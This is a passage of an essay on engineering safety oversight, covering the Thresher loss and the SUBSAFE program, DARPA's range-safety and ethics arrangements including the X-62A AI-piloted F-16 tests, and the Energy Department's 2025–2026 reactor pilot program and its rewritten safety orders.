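Rickover had already acted on one of the suspected weaknesses. Many of Thresher's pipes had silver-brazed joints, which are sealed with a melted silver alloy. According to *What Sank The Thresher?* in Invention & Technology, Rickover required welded joints in nuclear systems exposed to seawater after a brazed joint failed aboard Thresher in May 1961. Much of the other seawater piping kept its brazed joints. The written requirements for the nuclear and non-nuclear parts had been fairly similar, so the gap between the two probably came from how strictly each side enforced its requirements.

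Rickover's standards could not protect the reactor from flooding that started in a pipe his program was not responsible for. His program also had some involvement in the loss. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, he agreed in 1961 that Thresher should run its coolant pumps at high speed during deep dives so that it could accelerate quickly in an emergency. At that speed the pumps needed power from the steam-driven generators, whereas at low speed they could have kept running on the battery.

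Naval Reactors had also worked out how to drive a submarine for a few minutes after a reactor shutdown, using the heat left in the reactor. Rickover had authorized this on the missile submarine George Washington but not on Thresher, whose crew had to shut off the steam. It isn't clear why he didn't authorize it on Thresher. Limiting steam use after a shutdown may have been sensible for the reactor, but it removed a way of reaching the surface. The court found that no organization at any level of the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety.

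### An inspection that could not delay the ship

In November 1960 a brazed joint failed aboard the submarine Barbel at about 650 feet, and the investigation found poor quality control at Portsmouth, the shipyard that had built both Barbel and Thresher. By 1962 shipyards could test brazed joints with ultrasound. That August the Bureau of Ships, which was responsible for submarine design, ordered Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team working throughout Thresher's stay and to examine as many joints as possible.

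Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints in hazardous systems. The shipyard and the submarine force had agreed that workers would inspect the older ones only if this did not delay the ship. By November 29 workers had tested 145 joints and rejected 20 (13.8%). On December 4 the shipyard decided not to strip insulation from the pipes, which it would have had to do to test many more. It told nobody above Thresher's commanding officer about the decision or the test results. It had also failed to report that about 22% of the joints it tested on another submarine, Skipjack, were substandard.

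Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that more than 400 joints on Thresher were substandard if the untested joints were as bad as the tested ones. That estimate is rough because the team tested the most accessible joints first. A substandard joint was also not necessarily about to fail. Many senior officers believed that any joint that had survived about 40 deep dives must be sound. NASA's managers later reasoned similarly about O-rings and foam.

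The shipyard had expected to finish work on Thresher on January 18, 1963, but it moved the date five times, and the work took more than 100,000 worker-days instead of the planned 35,000. With the work already late, an inspection that was not allowed to cause delay was unlikely to be completed.

The Navy had handled a similar decision better that spring. When ultrasonic tests at another yard found eight substandard joints in Thresher's hydraulic systems, workers replaced two and the Bureau of Ships decided to accept the other six. The Bureau was responsible for the requirement, so it could properly grant that waiver, whereas Portsmouth in effect granted itself one in December.

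The court noted that the shipyard sometimes treated specifications "as goals rather than requirements." It recommended that the bureau approve all waivers and audit the yards more often. It also noted that the limit on the bureau's civilian staff had fallen from 3,800 to 3,100 in four years, while the Navy's annual shipbuilding program had grown from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The bureau might therefore have struggled to check the yards more closely even if it had wanted to.

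### The boundary and the evidence

SUBSAFE began in June 1963, and the Navy issued its certification rules that December. The rules apply inside a defined boundary, which contains the structures, systems and components critical to keeping the submarine watertight or recovering from flooding. Engineers mark the boundary on diagrams for each class of submarine. Other programs cover fire, weapons and reactor safety.

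SUBSAFE's narrow scope keeps the program focused, but it leaves the same kind of gap that Rickover's authority did. A fatal fire aboard the submarine Bonefish in 1988, for example, was outside that scope. Someone still has to consider how a fire, a flood and a reactor shutdown might combine.

Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies each submarine's design, material, fabrication and testing using what it calls "objective quality evidence." This evidence includes weld records, test results and approved waivers, with the signatures of the people responsible for the work. Sullivan explained that even a perfect weld by the best welder in the yard does not count if nobody recorded it.

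Certification can also lapse. Anyone who opens a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Crews and shipyards must also carry out periodic inspections. If they miss an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive until they complete the inspection or obtain a waiver.

After Thresher sank, the Navy limited all its submarines to a depth of 500 feet. The court advised keeping the limit on each submarine until the Navy had reassessed it for the weaknesses suspected in Thresher. Submarines awaiting certification could stay in service at less risk, but they could not dive as deep as they were designed to. This gave the people who wanted a submarine's full depth a reason to finish the safety work.

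### One request through three offices

The three offices are part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which took over this work from the Bureau of Ships. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a separate engineering directorate is the technical authority, and the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages SUBSAFE and checks compliance. The first report from NASA's comparison with the Navy describes how the three offices work together (NASA, 2002).

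Suppose a shipyard finishing an overhaul finds that a new seawater valve has a slightly thinner wall than its specification requires. A replacement would take six weeks to arrive. The yard can decide on some small departures from specification itself, within written limits, but this one exceeds them.

The program manager cannot waive the requirement and must send a formal request to the technical authority, where an engineer with a personal warrant for that type of equipment examines the risk. The engineer may accept the valve as it is, accept it only if the yard reinforces it, or reject it. The engineer must consult the program manager and the safety office, but the engineering directorate makes the final technical decision.

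The Navy's program manager can consider cost and schedule only when choosing among repairs the engineer has approved as safe. If the engineer approves both reinforcing the valve and replacing it, the manager can choose the cheaper or faster option. If the engineer approves only replacement, the submarine must wait until the valve is replaced.

The safety office then checks that the waiver is in the records and that the yard has met its conditions. Its auditors sample work across the submarine and trace at least three critical components in detail. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of representatives of the other two offices. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves their objection. A second review takes place after the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

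Under these rules, Portsmouth could not have quietly stopped testing Thresher's joints. Certification would have required the test results, so the yard would have had to finish the tests or ask the technical authority to excuse the missing ones.

In 2002, the same admiral held both the job that oversaw managers of new submarines and the job that oversaw the safety office, so the offices were less separate than they appeared on paper. He also certified new submarines. The engineering directorate had a different head, which made it the stronger check on him. The safety office's best protection was probably the rule that NASA summarized as "no certification, no submarine," because cutting the office's budget could delay the submarines that the program managers wanted to deliver.

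### The record since 1963

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and as of 2003 the Navy had not lost a submarine that did.

Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If so, the loss of Scorpion is not evidence for or against the program. It does show that the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea almost five years after SUBSAFE began.

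Luck cannot plausibly explain the improvement over the old rate, at which the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines in those 40 years. But that rate includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s, and only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. Cochino sank in 1949 after a battery explosion and Stickleback in 1958 after a collision. SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either kind of accident, so Thresher is the only clearly relevant loss in about 18 years. If such losses happened once every 18 years on average, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none in the next 40.

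The near misses suggest that the danger was greater than one loss implies. The court listed flooding incidents aboard eight submarines, including an earlier one on Thresher, and judged that several were nearly fatal. The Navy would probably have lost more submarines if it had changed nothing.

The Navy changed submarine design and operation as well as paperwork. Engineers installed a new emergency system that sent air to the ballast tanks by a shorter path with fewer restrictions. The court recommended welding larger pipe joints in new submarines. Rickover's program approved the use of leftover reactor heat on all nuclear submarines, and the Navy calculated which combinations of speed and depth were safe. SUBSAFE made sure that yards built and maintained the critical equipment as designed, but the better designs deserve much of the credit for the improvement in safety.

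The three-office structure also can't explain the whole record. The Navy had audited shipyards since 1963, but it didn't set up the safety office as an independent organization until September 1985, when more than half of the 40 years had passed.

### Complacency and forged tests

The Navy created that office partly because SUBSAFE was weakening. It had ordered an evaluation of the program in 1984, and the new office's audits then found discrepancies inside the boundary. After several equipment failures, the Navy's chief engineer asked a group of experienced submarine specialists to investigate. The rules had been in force for more than 20 years, but the group found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to see standards as goals, almost exactly what the court had found at Portsmouth.

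A worse failure was already under way at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that supplied steel castings for submarine hulls. Between 1985 and 2017, its director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel, according to federal prosecutors. The metallurgist told investigators that the Navy's requirement to test toughness at −100°F was "stupid." The requirement may have been stricter than necessary, but the metallurgist should have asked the technical authority to change it instead of, in effect, granting secret waivers.

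A colleague discovered the altered records in 2017. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in a settlement, and a judge sentenced the metallurgist to two and a half years in prison in 2022. The castings are not known to have caused any hull failures, but the Navy had to assess the affected submarines and pay for extra monitoring.

The fraud lasted 32 years, through the reforms of the 1980s and a 2002 visit by NASA, which admired the program and noted that several layers of quality checks extended to the shipbuilders' suppliers. But an auditor who compares a test record with a requirement will pass a forged number that meets it. The shipyards also tested critical material when it arrived, but they could not test a finished casting for toughness without damaging it, because the test requires breaking a sample. The Navy could have caught the fraud much earlier by testing spare samples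 from some of the batches in its own laboratory.

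## ARPA and DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military technology that may never work. The Defense Department founded it in 1958, partly because the Soviet Union had just launched the first satellite, and called it ARPA until 1972. Its program managers have unusual freedom to set goals and spend money, but they seldom write or waive the safety rules for their own projects. Those powers usually belong to whoever runs the missile range, airfield or laboratory where the work takes place.

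### Program managers on short terms

DARPA had about 100 program managers and a budget of $3.5 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). That is about $35 million for each manager. The agency runs no laboratories. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of its research and universities 18%, while federal laboratories and nonprofit organizations did most of the rest.

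A typical DARPA program manager comes from a university or a company and leaves after three to five years. Managers create their own programs and choose who will do the work. At the National Science Foundation, program managers must send proposals to panels of outside scientists and mostly follow the panels' rankings, but a DARPA manager doesn't have to consult outsiders. The manager's office head and the agency's director must agree to start or end a project. The manager sets the project's milestones in advance, and DARPA uses them to decide whether to keep funding it.

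DARPA says people join "to get something done, not build a career." A manager's short term works as a personal deadline, but a failed project does the manager little harm. During the Vietnam War, the agency funded a "mechanical elephant" to move through the jungle, until the agency's director called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could investigate.

This tolerance of failure removes one kind of schedule pressure. Bad news about the shuttle's foam threatened the schedule for building a space station, whereas a DARPA manager whose experiment fails has still produced a result. But a manager who leaves after four years will be gone if the technology hurts people in year ten. In the earlier model, that manager bears much of the harm from a delay and almost none of the harm from a loss that arrives late. Section heads at Naval Reactors usually stayed long enough to face the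 consequences of their mistakes.

### Rules that come with the site

The Department of Defense's *Management and Operation of the Major Range and Test Facility Base* (2010) makes the head of each major test range responsible for setting and enforcing safety policies and for keeping test vehicles within set limits. Everyone who tests there, including DARPA, must comply.

Test ranges get part of their money from user charges, an arrangement similar to the one that weakened NASA's safety offices. It probably matters less here, because a range has many customers and its own appropriations, so no single program manager can cut off its funding. The customer pays the direct costs of a canceled test, so a cancellation costs DARPA more than it costs the range.

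Universities have their own checks. Under federal rules, an institutional review board, which protects research subjects, must approve most experiments on people, and a Defense Department official also reviews them. Biosafety committees review research involving genetic engineering and dangerous microbes. Although many committee members work for the university receiving DARPA's money, they don't work for the program manager.

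These checks cover familiar hazards at established sites, a description that has fit some DARPA programs much better than others. DARPA could cancel any of the four programs in this table, but who could stop work on safety grounds differed greatly among them.

| Program | Who wrote the safety rules | Who could stop the work for safety |
|---|---|---|
| HTV-2 glider, 2010–2011 | The launch range | The range before launch, onboard software in flight |
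| Driverless vehicle races, 2004–2007 | DARPA | DARPA, by radio |
| X-62A fighter, from 2022 | Air Force test organizations | Air Force commanders on the ground, safety pilots in the air |
| Total Information Awareness, 2002–2003 | Nobody with specific responsibility for its main hazard | Congress |

### A glider at Mach 20

The Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2) was an uncrewed glider that Lockheed Martin built for DARPA to fly through the atmosphere at 20 times the speed of sound. An Air Force rocket launched it from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On its first flight, it headed for Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, according to Australian Aviation's *Prompt Global Strike missile test failure* (2010). At its planned speed of nearly 13,000 miles per hour (Breaking Defense, 2011), or about 3.6 miles per second, a glider that veered off course could quickly endanger people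 far from its planned path.

Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022) explains how the military now divides authority over such a launch. The range commander or a deputy decides every waiver that affects public safety. The range's safety office determines whether a vehicle needs a flight termination system, approves that system's design and sets the criteria for using it. The office must also avoid "undue or overly restrictive requirements." This edition came out after HTV-2 flew, but the standards catalog EverySpec lists a 2004 edition that covered Vandenberg.

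Traditionally, an officer on the ground tracks a rocket and sends a radio command to destroy it if it strays. DARPA's HTV-2 glider carried software that could end the flight on its own. The slides on the first flight in DARPA's *Falcon Hypersonic Technology Vehicle* call this the first use of an autonomous flight termination system. A DARPA spokesman told The Washington Times (2010) that if the software detected unsafe behavior, it would roll the glider over and send it down into the ocean.

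Officials still have to write the rules that such software applies. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a separate NASA system that applied rules set by range safety officials. One rule checked whether the rocket's predicted point of impact had left a permitted corridor, and another limited how long the rocket could fly without valid tracking data. Simpson, who worked at Kennedy Space Center, wrote that the system needed to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind" and that requirements for this did not yet exist. Officials who give software the authority to stop a flight must therefore make the hard decisions earlier and try to anticipate every failure.

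DARPA lost contact with the first glider about nine minutes into its flight on April 22, 2010. A review board spent six months investigating the cause. When the glider rolled, its flaps moved to correct the roll but also swung its nose sideways. The air then struck the glider at an angle and pushed against the correction, so the flaps had to move further, until they could no longer control the roll. DARPA decided to shift the glider's center of gravity, fly it at a lower angle and use small thrusters to help the flaps. DARPA reported in its slides that the second flight needed "no major redesign."

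On August 11, 2011, the second glider flew stably for nearly three minutes, so the changes had apparently worked. Then larger pieces of its skin than expected peeled away. The gaps created shock waves that repeatedly rolled the glider, and it recovered several times before the safety system brought it down in the ocean. (The Congressional Research Service later wrote that it had exploded, but the 2012 announcement in DARPA's file, which followed a seven-month investigation, describes a controlled descent.)

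Two losses in two flights would have been a disaster for Apollo or Naval Reactors, but DARPA found them useful, though disappointing, because each revealed a problem that ground tests and computer models had failed to predict. The range was responsible for protecting the public and had no stake in whether the glider survived. DARPA could therefore take large risks with its own hardware, but it had no authority to risk anyone else's safety.

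### Races without drivers

DARPA held driverless vehicle races in 2004, 2005 and 2007 and offered prizes to teams from universities, companies and elsewhere. The races had no range safety office, so DARPA had to create the safety rules itself.

A draft of DARPA's *Rules* prepared for a February 2003 conference warned that the agency did not claim that any vehicle was safe, even after inspection. By April, the *Rules* no longer required teams to provide a safety vehicle or develop their own emergency stop. DARPA now oversaw every vehicle on the route and supplied a radio-controlled stop that its staff could use to pause a vehicle or shut it down.

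Several days before the race, judges were to inspect each entry, watch a demonstration of its safety features and review the plans for its lasers and radars, according to an early version of DARPA's rules. The agency's staff had the final say on everything, and teams could not appeal.

None of the 15 vehicles in the 2004 race finished. The next year, four completed a 132-mile desert course within the ten-hour limit, Scientific American reported. The 2007 race took place in a mock city with human drivers in the traffic, and six vehicles finished, according to DARPA. In eight days of qualifying tests, the robots hit only one of the traffic cars. The drivers honked to alert officials to aggressive robots, DARPA said. In the final, the vehicles from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed.

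DARPA wanted the races to succeed, but it also wrote the rules, inspected the vehicles and had the power to stop them. NASA had concentrated its powers in much the same way before the Apollo 1 fire. But stopping a robot did little to set DARPA back, because the others could carry on and the agency did not need any particular team to win. Even when every team failed in 2004, the only result was another race with a bigger prize. The danger that a driverless truck might hit something was also much easier to recognize than the danger of the oxygen in the Apollo cabin.

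### An AI pilot with two people aboard

In December 2022, AI software controlled a real F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Air Combat Evolution (ACE) was a DARPA program to develop AI for dogfights. The aircraft, the X-62A, belonged to the Air Force Test Pilot School and could imitate the handling of other planes.

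DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the AI fought mock battles against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes how the team started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the planes came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

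The Air Force had long kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because of the risk and the lack of independent control. On the X-62A, safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, and a safety trip system could take control away from experimental software. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the trip system let engineers revise the AI after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

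Changing thousands of lines of flight software normally takes a long effort to show that the new version is safe. On the X-62A, much of the assurance came from the pilots and the trip system, which did not have to change every time the AI did. Their independent authority to stop the AI made the program faster, because the engineers did not have to prove in advance that each version would behave safely. This works only if the pilots or the trip system can act in time, so it made sense to begin with maneuvers that left them more room to intervene.

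Air Force test organizations, not DARPA, were in charge of the safety procedures. They use safety review boards, which examine a test plan before the flight. An independent reviewer can be defined fairly loosely. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the Air Force revised its local rules to let reviewers come from the unit doing the test and to let squadron commanders approve low-risk tests, which had previously required a group commander's approval. A reviewer from that unit might share a boss with the test team but would not answer to a DARPA program manager.

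The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only some of the 21 flights included dogfights. The combat tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

### Total Information Awareness

DARPA began Total Information Awareness in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. It aimed to identify terrorists by searching a huge collection of records for suspicious patterns. The danger was to people's privacy, and no equivalent of a range commander existed to limit it. Privacy laws might have restricted a working system, but they had much less bearing on research that relied largely on invented data.

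DARPA paid for some work on privacy, including software that would hide people's identities until an analyst had a good reason to see them. But the same office oversaw this work, and nobody independent could require the rest of the program to wait for it. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that DARPA had not formally assessed the privacy risks.

The American Civil Liberties Union and some members of Congress attacked the program as an abuse of power. Congress restricted the program's funding in early 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers also said that DARPA should not develop the technology for use against Americans without consulting Congress or following clear principles to protect civil liberties. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, two senators publicized a plan by Poindexter's office for a market in which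 traders would bet on political events, possibly including terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned, and Congress ended the program's funding in September.

Congress used its control of the budget, the only one of the five powers it could easily apply. This was effective but clumsy, and Congress acted after months of bad publicity instead of at the design stage. The measure was also incomplete, because Congress allowed intelligence agencies to keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that major parts of the program had moved to an office at the National Security Agency. The privacy research had stopped, so the intelligence agencies got the search tools without the work meant to limit them.

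### Hazards after the handover

DARPA's defenders can make a good case against giving the agency a central safety office. Its projects are small and end after a few years. Ranges and laboratories already have people who understand the local hazards, and the program manager cannot overrule them. A central office would have to judge gliders, brain implants and insects, and it would probably know less about each than the existing reviewers do. It might also make managers avoid the risky ideas DARPA exists to try. The HTV-2 and X-62A flights support this argument, since both programs tried something very uncertain and, as far as is known, hurt no one.

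Critics can reply that a small, supervised test shows little about what happens once thousands of people use the technology without the original safeguards. DARPA is poorly placed to deal with that because it pays for research and demonstrations but generally not for later development, which a military service or a company has to take over. The Congressional Research Service notes that responsibility for this handover falls largely on individual program managers. In 1974, GAO, Congress's auditor, first complained about DARPA's poor records of such transfers, and it was still finding gaps four decades later.

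DARPA's driverless car races used inspections, closed courses and officials who could stop the cars remotely, but these measures did not carry over when companies took up the technology. Ten years after the first race, DARPA wrote that commercial and military uses were spreading, though it was hard to measure how much the races had contributed. Uber built up its driverless car program by hiring dozens of researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, whose team had won the 2007 race. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticized Uber for inadequate safety procedures.

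A safety office at DARPA could not have prevented Herzberg's death, because it would have had no authority over Uber. The crash is a better argument for strong rules for companies that adopt the technology, set by a state regulator or by the company itself. This approach seems right for most hardware, because someone has to build, buy or license the product, and a regulator can intervene at that point.

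That argument is less convincing when knowledge alone could do the harm. DARPA's Insect Allies program aimed to use insects to carry viruses that would alter crops in the field, so that farmers could respond to drought or disease within one growing season. In October 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in *Science* that simpler versions of the method could become weapons against almost any crop. They also warned that other countries might see the program as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

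DARPA replied that the work would end with demonstrations in secure greenhouses, that it was not funding any outdoor release, and that regulatory approval had been part of the program from the start. These were sensible precautions against an escape, but they did little to answer the critics' main worry. Publishing the method would be enough to let others copy it for a weapon, and no greenhouse rule or later product license would apply to them. In such cases, objections are most useful before the research begins, when the program manager has the most influence.

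### The National Academies' advice

DARPA had already asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to handle ethical, legal and social problems in military research. Their committee reported in 2014 that experts understood these problems much less well for military technology than for civilian science. It recommended that agencies do five things:

- screen proposed projects for possible concerns
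- review more closely any proposals that raise them
- watch for new problems during the research and change course if necessary
- consult different parts of the public as needed
- periodically check whether these procedures are working

DARPA told the Congressional Research Service that it had adopted a strategy based partly on this advice, which it followed from the time managers designed a program until the program ended. In 2017 its director reviewed the strategy with the agency's biology office and three outside experts. DARPA considered the strategy effective, citing "positive feedback" from specialists in the field. The agency had also required managers of neuroscience programs to consult an independent ethics panel from the start.

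It is hard to tell how much this changed. The favorable verdict came from DARPA itself, and positive feedback doesn't show that any project was altered or canceled. The dispute over Insect Allies arose a year after the 2017 review, but that doesn't prove the screening failed, since DARPA may have considered the same objections and rejected them. Still, screening and consultation only produce advice. An ethics panel that can't withhold money depends on the program manager's willingness to listen, and a manager with three years left may not want to spend a year redesigning the project.

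### Weapons that choose targets

Computer scientists raised a similar objection to an earlier DARPA program, Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion on AI and advanced computing between 1983 and 1993. Its planned applications included a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Severo Ornstein, who had helped build ARPA's computer network, criticized the plan in 1984 with Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. They argued that AI would be least reliable in situations its designers had not foreseen, which are common in war and hard to reproduce in tests. They also feared that military leaders would come to depend on it in a nuclear crisis.

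The program fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence, so the military never had the chance to rely on the technology as critics had feared. Their argument was mainly about how people would use the technology after DARPA had finished with it, and safe experiments could not have settled that question.

DARPA has since paid for research on how to test for some of these problems. In 2024 it invited proposals for its ASIMOV program, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready to handle it (DARPA, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, 2024). By December 2024 the agency had awarded seven contracts for different approaches (DARPA, 2024). The program develops benchmarks for weapons testers and does not build autonomous systems (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Wanted*). A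 good benchmark would help with verification, but someone else would have to decide what score a weapon needs and reject those that fall short.

The Defense Department sets some safety requirements for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it.

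The first of these approvals probably comes after DARPA's part of the work is over in most cases, since the agency seldom pays for formal development. The directive therefore puts a check at the handover, where DARPA's influence is weakest, and gives it to officials who did not start the project but are still part of the department that wants the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

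## The Energy Department's reactor pilot program, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors and try to start them by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. Private companies would design, build and pay for the reactors. The department would be responsible both for meeting the deadline and for judging whether the reactors were safe. Congress had ended that combination for commercial nuclear power half a century earlier.

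### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, where Rickover held one of his two posts, encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and also decided whether those plants were safe. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency that took over the safety work, called this "a very strong conflict of interest" in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing of commercial reactors to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. Research, weapons work and Naval Reactors went to another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department. Naval Reactors kept its combined role.

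The department could still regulate its own reactors. Until 2025 these were usually a few reactors on government land, used for research or weapons work. The exception made some sense because the department's laboratories had been building experimental reactors for decades and had an established way of reviewing their safety.

Companies with new reactor designs grew frustrated with the NRC. In 2022 it rejected an application from the startup Oklo, citing "significant information gaps" in the company's account of possible accidents. Isaiah Taylor, founder of the startup Valar Atomics, told NPR that the NRC "is not built for R&D" and that developers can learn only by turning reactors on.

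### An order to approve

Under Trump's order, the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors," with "the goal of achieving criticality" in each by July 4, 2026. The approvals were therefore mandatory, while criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, was only a goal. A regulator can normally reject every application, but the secretary, Chris Wright, had to approve three. He still had some freedom to reject projects, because the department chose 11 from 10 companies in August 2025 and could have turned down eight of them and still complied.

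Three of the 11 projects belonged to Oklo, including a test version of the design the NRC had rejected. Wright sat on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary. An Oklo spokesperson said the company had won its place in an open competition and had continued its safety analyses since 2022.

The order allowed just over 13 months for design reviews, approval and construction. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said that constructing a research reactor typically takes at least two years.

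In June 2025 department officials met company leaders at the nuclear industry's main lobby group in Washington and offered them faster approval, but no money. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, said the officials' job was to ensure the government was "no longer a barrier." He said those overseeing safety would do "whatever we need" so that the government didn't stop a company from reaching criticality on time. His remarks show what the department was telling companies to expect, though they don't prove that reviewers lowered their standards.

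The officials also said that the department would regulate every reactor in the program, including those outside its national laboratories. Companies could therefore build on private or state sites without an NRC license, as long as they were testing a reactor and not selling its power. The NRC lent the program about a dozen staff but had no vote.

| Power | Commercial reactor | Pilot program reactor |
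|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | NRC, after public comment | Energy Department, often without public comment |
| Reviewing the design | NRC | Energy Department, with staff on loan from the NRC |
| Permitting startup | NRC | Energy Department |
| Meeting the target date | The company | The company and the Energy Department |

In the earlier model's terms, the department had taken on a large share of the cost of delay, which an outside regulator normally avoids.

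About 30 department experts and the NRC's dozen reviewed the designs, or roughly four people per project if they divided the work evenly. In November 2025 the nuclear energy office e-mailed university reactor specialists to ask for volunteers, mentioning "anticipated resource constraints." The department said it was only finding out which specialists could help speed up the reviews.

Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to help move its application along, according to a memo described in Brumfiel's NPR investigation, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The team's members came from the secretary's office, the department's legal office and its nuclear energy office, and all reported directly to Secretary Wright. This could be harmless if the team only chases missing paperwork, but a reviewer who wanted another month would know that the person asking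 about the delay worked for Wright. Wright was also at the top of the reviewers' chain of command, and he was publicly promising to have "multiple nuclear reactors critical" before the deadline.

### New rules, shared with the companies

The department's reactors are subject to federal regulations and to the department's internal directives, which it calls "orders." The regulations have the force of law, and the department must publish any proposed change and let the public comment. The orders contain much of the practical detail, and the department can change them without telling anyone outside it.

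In January 2026 the Energy Department wanted to drop some worker safety standards, including ones on welding and respirators. It had to publish this plan because the standards were in regulations. By then it had already rewritten more than a dozen orders and given them to the companies without making them public. Safety staff based mainly at Idaho National Laboratory did the rewriting.

NPR obtained copies of the revised orders and found that the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the cut pages covered security. The department replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order. The old directives had detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills, physical barriers and how many hours guards could work. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the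 nuclear industry, said that companies could now "write their own ticket" on security.

Page counts are a crude measure of safety, and a reactor that runs at the power of a light bulb may not need 500 pages on security. The fuel matters more. Uranium for today's power plants contains less than 5% of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Two of the pilot reactors, one built by Valar and the other by Antares Nuclear, use fuel with 19.75%, which would be more useful to a thief trying to make a weapon.

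The Energy Department had prohibited the discharge of radioactive material into public sewers, with a few exceptions, but the new order said only that companies "should" avoid it. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called this kind of change "a loosening of regulation." The department also stopped requiring the "best available technology" to protect water supplies, and it raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation.

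The department also removed the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which requires companies to keep radiation exposure as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. For example, if the limit is 50 units a year and a company can cheaply keep workers' exposure to 10, it must do so. Without ALARA, a company could use less concrete shielding or let people work longer shifts near the reactor, according to Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer.

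Huff thought the ALARA principle was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it more strictly than was reasonable. Caffrey agreed that it cost the industry money but didn't think it had been "incredibly problematic." A regulator could reasonably agree with either specialist, but how the department made the change is harder to defend. Brumfiel found that it had begun removing ALARA from the orders as early as August 2025, before Wright signed a memo approving the end of ALARA in January 2026.

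The department also dropped the requirement for a "cognizant system engineer," a person responsible for understanding one of the systems whose failure could cause a severe accident. Naval Reactors similarly assigns equipment to cognizant engineers. At a startup with a few dozen engineers, everyone may know who understands the cooling system, but the requirement matters more when that person leaves or when two people each assume that the other is keeping track.

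Some of the cuts may not have saved the companies time. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said that explicit rules had shown contractors how to comply. Campbell pointed out that the old orders also helped companies comply with other laws. For example, a company that follows the new wording on sewers could still violate the Clean Water Act.

### The department's defense

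The department said that safety was its top priority and that the rules it had cut were "unnecessary." It described the copies it had given the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety standards. The copies were marked "Approved" on their covers, with no indication that they were drafts, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). In February 2026, the department responded to a records request by notifying NPR that the orders were on a public website.

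Consulting the companies was reasonable, since nobody knows their designs better. But they had good reason to point out requirements that were too strict and little reason to mention any that were too weak. Public comment might have identified the weak ones. Huff was open to changing the radiation rule but still wanted a public discussion of the environmental rules.

The best argument for lighter rules is that these reactors are small. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer who has followed the program closely, noted that a smaller reactor has a less serious worst-case accident. Trump's order also cited "passive safety mechanisms," which rely on physical effects such as gravity or natural circulation instead of pumps and operators. Some of the designs use fuel that withstands much higher temperatures than ordinary fuel.

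The department used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it created an exclusion from environmental review for advanced reactors. Trump's order had called for such exclusions for "reactors within certain parameters," according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors*. The department took comments for about a month after announcing the change, according to its page *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*.

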